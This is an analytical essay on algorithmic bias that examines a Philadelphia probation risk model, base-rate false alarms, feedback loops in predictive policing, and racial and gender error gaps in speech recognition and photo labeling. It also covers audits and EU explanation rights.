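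Model C did worse on the other set, 15,088 cases from 2001 that Barnes and Hyatt had not used to build it. Only 472 of its 2,253 high-risk ratings were correct, or 21%, and it missed 65% of the serious offenders. By the same calculation, using the model on these cases is better than rating nobody high risk only if a missed offender is more than about 3.8 times as bad as a false alarm. At the department's own ratio of 2.6, using the model is worse. Barnes and Hyatt suggest that the older cases may have been somewhat different. The earlier results may also have been too favorable, because many people appeared in the main data more than once, with overlapping cases, so a tree could be tested on someone whose outcome was in effect already in its training data. Still, 45% of the people the model rated high risk in the 2001 group had committed a serious offense within eight years, against 14% of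 those it rated low risk.

The report also states that people rated high risk were "more than 13 times more likely" to commit a serious offense than the others, and the National Institute of Justice repeated the figure. The actual rates were 37.8% and 4.4%, so the high-risk group was about 8.6 times as likely to commit one. Thirteen is the ratio of the odds (7,112 to 11,700 against 4,468 to 96,655), which is always larger than the ratio of the rates when the first group has the higher risk.

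A cost ratio also depends on whose costs it includes. Barnes and Hyatt describe a false alarm as an unwarranted use of the agency's resources. They don't count the burden on a person like Gates, who had to report every week.

### Finding seven people in a country

Rarer outcomes produce a larger share of false alarms. Berk's earlier model predicted only homicide and attempted homicide. In a test group of 30,000 people, 322 were charged with either crime. The model flagged 1,764 people, and 137 of them, or 8%, were among those charged.

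Merity ridicules a far more extreme case, an attempt to find "seven people out of the population of an entire country" and use the result for drone strikes. He doesn't name the program, but the description fits SKYNET, which the US National Security Agency used to search Pakistani phone records for terrorist couriers. Suppose a country has 50 million phone users, seven of them couriers. A program with Model C's error rates from the table would find about four of the seven and flag 5.4 million innocent people. Even a program that found all seven and wrongly flagged only one innocent person in 1,000 would list about 50,000 people, and a person picked at random from that list would have a 99.99% chance of being innocent.

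Seven known cases are also too few to learn from or to test on. If a program trained on six of them finds the seventh, that could easily be luck.

Merity goes a little too far in concluding that such a model is useless as "any basis for prediction". Cutting 50 million names to 50,000 could help investigators who then look for independent evidence, though it could not justify killing anyone on the list. How many false alarms are acceptable depends on what happens to the people flagged. In Philadelphia, they had more frequent appointments.

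### Can a model correct for bias?

The strongest reply to Merity's view of biased data is a blog post by Chris Stucchio (2016). Stucchio argues that there is no reason to expect an algorithm to share human prejudices, and that with enough information it will correct for them. He tests this with a simulation of college admissions.

Each of 1,000 imaginary applicants has an ability, drawn at random in the same way for everyone. About a quarter of them belong to a group that the tests treat unfairly. Two test scores depend on ability and luck, and members of the group then lose 0.5 from each score. Later performance at college also depends on ability and luck, with no penalty. Stucchio fits the formula

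predicted performance = a × (first score) + b × (second score) + c × (group membership)

where membership is 1 for members and 0 for everyone else. The best fit has a = 0.35, b = 0.34 and c = +0.32. The unfair tests cost each member about 0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.34 = 0.34 in predicted performance, and the third term gives nearly all of it back. Nobody told the program that the tests were unfair. It found the correction because members did better at college than their scores suggested.

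If Stucchio deletes group membership from the data, the correction disappears, and the formula predicts about 0.30 less for members than for equally able nonmembers. Adding three features that are more common among members restores part of the correction. The usual precaution of removing race and everything correlated with it would therefore hurt the people it is meant to protect.

The argument is sound, but it assumes that outcomes are recorded fairly. Suppose that professors also mark members of the group down by 0.5. Because the fit is linear, only c changes, falling by exactly 0.5, from +0.32 to −0.18. Members now lose points for belonging to the group in addition to the points they lose through the unfair tests. The formula predicts about half a point less for them than for others of the same ability, reproducing the professors' prejudice in full. In this case, deleting group membership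 would reduce the gap to about 0.35.

Whether to include race therefore depends on which part of the data is biased, which the algorithm cannot determine on its own. Stucchio acknowledges a version of this problem when he notes that the fitted model cannot distinguish a test biased against a group from a group that actually performs better than its scores predict.

### Arrests as labels, and feedback

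The Philadelphia model learned from criminal charges, which depend on what police and prosecutors did as well as what the person did. So O'Neil's objection to Chicago's program, that arrests partly reflect where police look, also applies here. David Rudovsky, a civil rights lawyer, told Popp that putting as many officers in the university's dormitories as in North Philadelphia would produce different arrests.

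Berk conceded that arrests are an imperfect record but said that "arrests predict better" than convictions. That is a weaker argument for using arrests if the model is predicting another arrest or charge. When police patrol one neighborhood more heavily year after year, its residents' past arrests will predict their future arrests even if they commit no more crime than anyone else.

The problem is smaller for the high-risk category, because victims usually report robberies and serious assaults wherever the police are. But the features that lead to a high-risk rating include all earlier adult charges, including drug charges. This resembles Stucchio's first case, in which the inputs are biased, the outcome is fairer, and leaving out race prevents the model from correcting for the bias. Black probationers with extra drug arrests may therefore have received higher ratings than they deserved.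 Error rates by race would help settle whether they did.

Biased arrest records can also sustain the feedback loop that Merity warns of. Suppose two districts have equal amounts of drug crime, and a police force has 100 patrols that each record one offense. Out of habit, the force sends 60 patrols to the first district and 40 to the second, so it records 60 offenses in the first and 40 in the second. If a model then assigns patrols in proportion to recorded crime, the next year's figures are again 60 and 40, and no one could tell from the records that the districts have equal crime. If the force instead sends every patrol to the district with the higher forecast, the figures become 100 and 0. Feedback can therefore preserve a bias or enlarge it, depending on how people act on the forecasts. Crimes reported by the public weaken the loop, because those records don't depend on patrols.

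Kristian Lum and William Isaac simulated such a loop in *To Predict and Serve?* (2016). They applied the published algorithm behind PredPol, a commercial policing program, to drug crime records from Oakland, California. Surveys suggested that black and white residents used drugs at similar rates, but the algorithm would have directed police toward black residents at about twice the rate of white residents. When Lum and Isaac added crimes to the records for the targeted places, to simulate what extra patrols would find, the forecasts for those places rose further.

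A field experiment in Los Angeles was more reassuring. Brantingham, Valasek and Mohler, in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (2018), compared days when officers followed an algorithm's forecasts with days when they followed human analysts' forecasts, and found no significant difference in the racial makeup of arrests. This shows that the algorithm added little bias to existing practice, but not that existing practice was fair, since the analysts also worked from police records.

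In Philadelphia, feedback could have had little effect on Model C's training data, because the cases began between 2002 and 2007 and nearly all of the two-year follow-up was over before the first live forecast in March 2009. A feedback loop could still affect an individual without any retraining. Officers watch a high-risk person more closely, so they are more likely to notice a broken rule, which can lead to a stay in jail. Jail stays were the most important feature in the model overall, so the person's next forecast could be worse even if their behavior was the same as that of someone under lighter supervision. The experiment with low-risk probationers found no sign that closer supervision led to more recorded crime, but it did not test this for people at higher risk. The National Institute of Justice also notes that the forecasting project did not examine the effects of intensive supervision.

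## Errors that skilled teams miss, and the safeguards Merity considered

Barnes and Hyatt published enough about the Philadelphia model for outsiders to find its weak points. Merity's comparison with software security is about faults that builders overlook. Skill helps, but testers mostly find the faults they think to look for. A programmer may test that a login page accepts the right password and refuses a wrong one. The page can pass both tests and still let in anyone who types a certain string of code, and nobody notices until a thief tries it. A model can likewise score well on past cases while failing most members of some group.

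The comparison understates how easily prejudice escapes notice. A prejudiced model does harm in ordinary use, and its victims may have no sign of it. For example, a woman whose captions are full of mistakes doesn't see how a man's turned out. A security hole does harm only when someone exploits it, and stolen money or data often expose the thief. Merity writes that ignorance of a model's intricacies is "just gross negligence", which fits awkwardly with his claim that the most competent people miss such faults. He may mean that it is negligent not to look for them.

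### How an average hides a group

Merity's illustration is an arithmetic exam in which 99% of the questions are additions. A student who cannot multiply at all can still score 99%. Hardt's name checker, whose 5% error rate hid mistakes on half of the ethnic names, has the same problem. If p is the smaller group's share of cases, then

overall error = p × (smaller group's error) + (1 − p) × (everyone else's error)

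If a group makes up 10% of cases, cutting everyone else's error rate by one percentage point improves overall accuracy as much as cutting the group's error rate by nine points. A team judged on overall accuracy will therefore tend to work on the majority's errors.

The model's error rate is often higher for the smaller group because it has fewer examples of that group. Hardt adds that patterns can also differ between groups. Among white Americans a short, common name suggests a real profile, but in some ethnic groups real names are often long and unique. Adding more data about the majority strengthens a rule that is wrong for the minority.

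Having little data about a group can hurt its members even when a model's estimates are right. Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman called this "uncertainty bias" in the 2016 paper on European law that Merity's essay links to. Suppose 95% of past borrowers in each of two groups repaid their loans, and a cautious lender approves a group only if the lower end of a 95% confidence interval is above 90%. For a group with 400 past borrowers, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.95 × 0.05 ÷ 400), or 2.1 points, so the lower end is 92.9% and the lender approves. For a group with 50, the margin is 6.0 points, so the lower end is 89.0% and the lender refuses. People who get no loans produce no repayment records, so the lender continues to have little data about the smaller group.

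Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, came across a real case of a misleading average. They measured speech recognition by its word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) ÷ words actually spoken

On Common Voice, a public collection of recordings, the medium version of OpenAI's Whisper had an overall error rate of 12.6%, and a larger version had 11.0%. But for speakers with Indian accents, the error rate was 13.2% with the medium version and 19.0% with the larger one. These speakers made only 511 of the roughly 16,400 recordings, so their extra errors added about 0.2 percentage points to the larger version's overall rate. About half of the larger version's errors on their speech were words nobody had said, including loops such as "the 1st day of the 1st day of". A shortage of Indian speakers in the training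 data cannot fully explain the problem, because the medium version made fewer errors on the same recordings.

### How Google "fixed" Google Photos

Google released its Photos app in May 2015. A couple of months later, the software developer Jacky Alciné found it had labeled pictures of him and a friend, who are both Black, as "gorillas". Merity calls this a horrible blunder but says Google fixed it quickly. Google stopped the label from appearing by blocking the word. WIRED's *When It Comes to Gorillas, Google Photos Remains Blind* (2018) describes a test with 40,000 pictures in which the app found pandas and poodles but returned nothing for "gorilla", "chimp" or "monkey". Google confirmed it had blocked these terms.

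The block later grew to cover baboons and orangutans. Searches for both had worked in WIRED's test, but The New York Times' *Google's Photo App Still Can't Find Gorillas* (2023) reported that they now failed. A Google spokesman said the benefit of such labels did not outweigh the risk of harm. Margaret Mitchell, who co-founded Google's Ethical AI group, also defended removing the gorilla label "at least for a while", since few people need it and the insult is serious. Removing the label is a reasonable product decision, but it does not repair the model, and outsiders cannot tell whether the model would still make the mistake. Vicente Ordóñez, a computer vision researcher, guessed that Google's and Apple's software could now distinguish primates from people and that the companies feared for their reputations.

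Two former Google employees told The New York Times that the training data had too few photos of Black people, which supports Merity's explanation. They also said that Google had asked too few employees to try the feature before its release. According to a person familiar with a later incident, Google discovered in internal tests that its Nest security camera mistook some Black people for animals, and fixed the problem before customers had the product.

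Some errors, though, are too rare for a test to catch. Suppose an app makes an offensive mistake once in ten million photos. A test on 100,000 photos has a 1% chance of including one. Google Photos had 500 million users by 2018, and if each had stored 100 photos, the app would have made about 5,000 such mistakes. Errors this rare would barely change even an accuracy figure for Black users alone.

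### Does speech recognition work better for men?

Merity thought his other Google example was more insidious. He wrote that the company's speech recognition worked better for men than for women, a "consistent negative penalty" on people outside "the majority or targeted class". Women are not a minority, so a shortage of women's recordings can explain the gap only if the training data was mostly of men.

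He probably had in mind an analysis that the linguist Rachael Tatman published in 2016. According to the Eticas Foundation, Tatman checked 1,500 words from 50 YouTube videos and found that the automatic captions were right for 47% of women's words and 60% of men's. In *Gender and Dialect Bias in YouTube’s Automatic Captions* (2017), Tatman tested the captions on 80 people from five English-speaking regions reading lists of words with several common pronunciations. The average error rate was again higher for women, but not in Scotland, where it was 52% for women and 55% for men.

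Google's training data were secret, but Tatman pointed out that men supply about 69% of the speech in TIMIT, a widely used collection of recordings. Tatman also tested whether pitch was to blame by shifting one woman's recording up and down by as much as 60 hertz. The captions got only 9 of 434 words wrong, or 2%, and pitch had no significant effect. (The paper mistakenly gives the rate as .002.) With so few errors, an effect would have been hard to detect. But the test does show that the software could caption a woman almost perfectly when she read the list slowly and clearly in a quiet room.

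*Effects of Talker Dialect, Gender & Race on Accuracy* (Tatman and Kasten, 2017) found no reliable gender difference in either YouTube's captions or Microsoft's Bing Speech. YouTube's error rate did differ by race and was lowest for white speakers. *Fair or Fare?* (Dubois, Holliday and colleagues, 2024) tested seven platforms, including YouTube and Zoom, on talks by 846 TED speakers and found a higher error rate for men on all seven. *Dialect and Gender Bias in YouTube's Spanish Captioning System* (Jimenez and Kern, 2026) found almost no difference among 278 Spanish speakers from seven countries.

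| Study | Speech | Women's word error rate | Men's word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tatman | YouTube, English word lists | 51% | 37% |
| Dubois and colleagues | Seven platforms, TED talks | 5.9% | 7.6% |
| Jimenez and Kern | YouTube, Spanish sentences | 20% | 21% |
| Ginjala and colleagues | Whisper's larger version, Common Voice | 11.1% | 11.1% |
| Ginjala and colleagues | Whisper's larger version, Fair-Speech | 6.8% | 9.0% |

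All nine models that Ginjala and colleagues tested did worse on men's speech than on women's in Fair-Speech, a Meta collection of Americans reading from the same set of prompts. Speaking style may account for some of the variation between studies. For example, Dubois and colleagues suggest that women may speak more formally in a rehearsed talk. Merity's statement was therefore accurate about the videos in Tatman's sample but not as a general rule, because the penalty was not "consistent" across studies.

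Race would have been a better example. Allison Koenecke and colleagues found in 2020 that five commercial speech recognition systems averaged error rates of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. According to *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (2026), the gap remained when both groups spoke identical phrases. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (Scott, Liang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google's system got 26% of words wrong for African Americans and 16% for white Americans in 2022, although the study had only four speakers from each group. It links the errors to particular features of pronunciation, such as the vowels in "cot" and "caught".

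In Ginjala and colleagues' tests, every model had its highest error rate on Black speakers. The most accurate model got 8.5% of their words wrong, compared with 2.8% for white speakers. Dubois and colleagues found no significant racial difference but warn that prominent people giving rehearsed talks may not speak as they do elsewhere.

Scarce data may explain part of the racial gap, but larger groups do not always get better results. On Fair-Speech, Whisper's larger version had an error rate of 9.4% for white speakers and 3.3% for Asian speakers. *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (2018) distinguishes unfairness caused by too few examples from other kinds, and recommends collecting more data when scarcity is the cause. A developer can check by training one model on half of the data and another on all of it. If the second model makes clearly fewer errors on a group, more examples will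 probably help. Otherwise, the cause may be the model's design or the kind of information recorded in the data.

These studies also complicate the idea that skilled teams miss such errors. When Dubois and colleagues sent their results to the companies, YouTube and Microsoft replied that the findings agreed with their internal testing. By then, at least, the teams knew about the differences but had not removed them.

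### A checklist like OWASP's

OWASP, originally the Open Web Application Security Project, is a non-profit that publishes lists of common security flaws and ways to prevent them. Merity suggested that machine learning might need an equivalent, which would tell developers to balance their datasets, remove sensitive features (though this can backfire, as Stucchio's simulation showed) and keep test data separate from training data. He doubted this would be enough, because despite OWASP's advice the average web application is "horrendously insecure", usually because of the most obvious faults.

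His list omits measuring errors separately for each group, the step that exposed the gaps in speech recognition. Balanced data do not guarantee equal error rates, and a properly separated test set still gives a misleadingly good average if it includes few members of a minority. Measuring by group also requires records of race or gender. A team that deletes this information everywhere, rather than only from the model's inputs, can no longer check for prejudice.

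OWASP's work on machine learning has mainly been about defending models against attackers. OWASP (2023) published a Machine Learning Security Top 10, and all ten entries, as the security company Astra lists them, are attacks or risks of attack, such as stealing a model or poisoning its training data. The list therefore leaves out models that treat a group badly with no attacker involved. OWASP's *General controls* mentions "unwanted bias" as a risk that comes from data, and its AI Exchange handbook has a short passage on fairness in the chapter on privacy. In November 2025 OWASP published a testing guide with 44 test cases. SkillsCat's *OWASP AI Testing Guide*, a third-party summary, includes bias among the failures beyond ordinary security that the guide addresses.

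The Commonwealth of Virginia's *AI Bias and Fairness Guidebook* is closer to what Merity wanted. It tells users to identify the protected groups, choose a measure of success for each and split the data accordingly. They then calculate the differences between groups, check whether chance could explain them, and look at combinations such as race and gender together. Scarce data also make these checks less reliable. If a model is wrong about 5 of the 50 people from a group in the test data, its true error rate for that group could plausibly be from 4% to 21%. The small groups that a model is more likely to serve badly are therefore also less likely to have enough test cases to show the problem.

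### Certification and audits

Merity called it "insane" to hope for certification, since even the people who write code for nuclear power plants don't need a certificate. His argument applies only to licensing programmers. Nuclear regulators review a plant's safety software regardless of who wrote it, and a regulator could examine a model the same way.

In 2022, NIST, the US standards agency, published voluntary guidance on bias in AI. Companies can also be certified under ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for how organizations manage AI, but the certification does not cover whether a model has equal error rates. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires developers of high-risk systems, including many used for hiring and credit scoring, to examine their training data for bias and to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements before selling it. For most of these systems,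 the developers do the assessment themselves.

New York City requires an outside auditor. Since July 2023 the city has enforced a law under which employers may use certain automated hiring tools only if an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary. The main measure is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ selection rate of the most-selected group

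If a filter selects 15% of white applicants and 10% of black applicants, the ratio for black applicants is 0.67. American regulators have long treated ratios below 0.8 as a warning sign, but the city's law sets no minimum. The law itself does not stop an employer from publishing the 0.67 ratio and continuing to use the filter.

Lucas Wright and colleagues examined 391 employers for *Null Compliance* (2024) and found only 18 published audit reports. Employers without one had not necessarily broken the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. Enforcement was also weak. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the city's enforcement agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance, while state auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies.

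An audit of face analysis software had better results. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published the error rates of three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini later repeated the test. For darker-skinned women, Microsoft's error rate had fallen from 20.8% to 1.5%, IBM's from 34.7% to 17.0% and that of the Chinese company Face++ from 34.5% to 4.1%. Amazon, which was not in the first audit, had an error rate of 31.4%. This suggests that public criticism pushed the named companies to improve, although both audits used the same photographs and the gains might be smaller on others. Unlike New York's employers, the companies had no say in whether the audit took place or what the researchers published.

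### The right to an explanation

Merity was slightly more hopeful about European law. Goodman and Flaxman had argued that the General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in 2018, would in practice let people demand an explanation of an algorithm's decision about them. Merity thought the rules "loose" and likely to cause many problems. He also warned that nobody had a reliable way to explain many models' predictions in human terms, but he welcomed the law for exposing this weakness.

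Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied in a 2017 article that the regulation contained no such right. It mentions an explanation of a particular decision only in a recital, which is not legally binding. The binding articles require "meaningful information about the logic involved", which the three read as a general description of how a system works. They also noted that the rules on automated decisions cover only those made solely by a machine, so a company might avoid the rules by having an employee take part.

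The EU Court of Justice took a broader view on February 27, 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to produce that result. Explaining how different personal data would have changed the result might be enough, but providing a complex formula would not. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which then decides what the customer may see. Loomis, in Wisconsin, got no comparable review of how COMPAS weighed his answers.

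The ruling also makes Merity's technical objection less serious. A company can rerun a model with a higher income and see whether the answer changes, even if nobody understands the model's inner workings. However, an applicant who learns that another €200 a month would have secured the contract still doesn't know whether people from another group needed less. Finding that out requires comparing many applicants.

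Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation for people significantly harmed by a decision based on certain high-risk systems. The right applies even if a human makes the final decision, which closes the gap that Wachter and colleagues described. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Under the Act as passed, the right starts on August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the Act's main rules for high-risk systems until as late as December 2027. The proposal did not name Article 86, but it would delay the rules that define a high-risk system.
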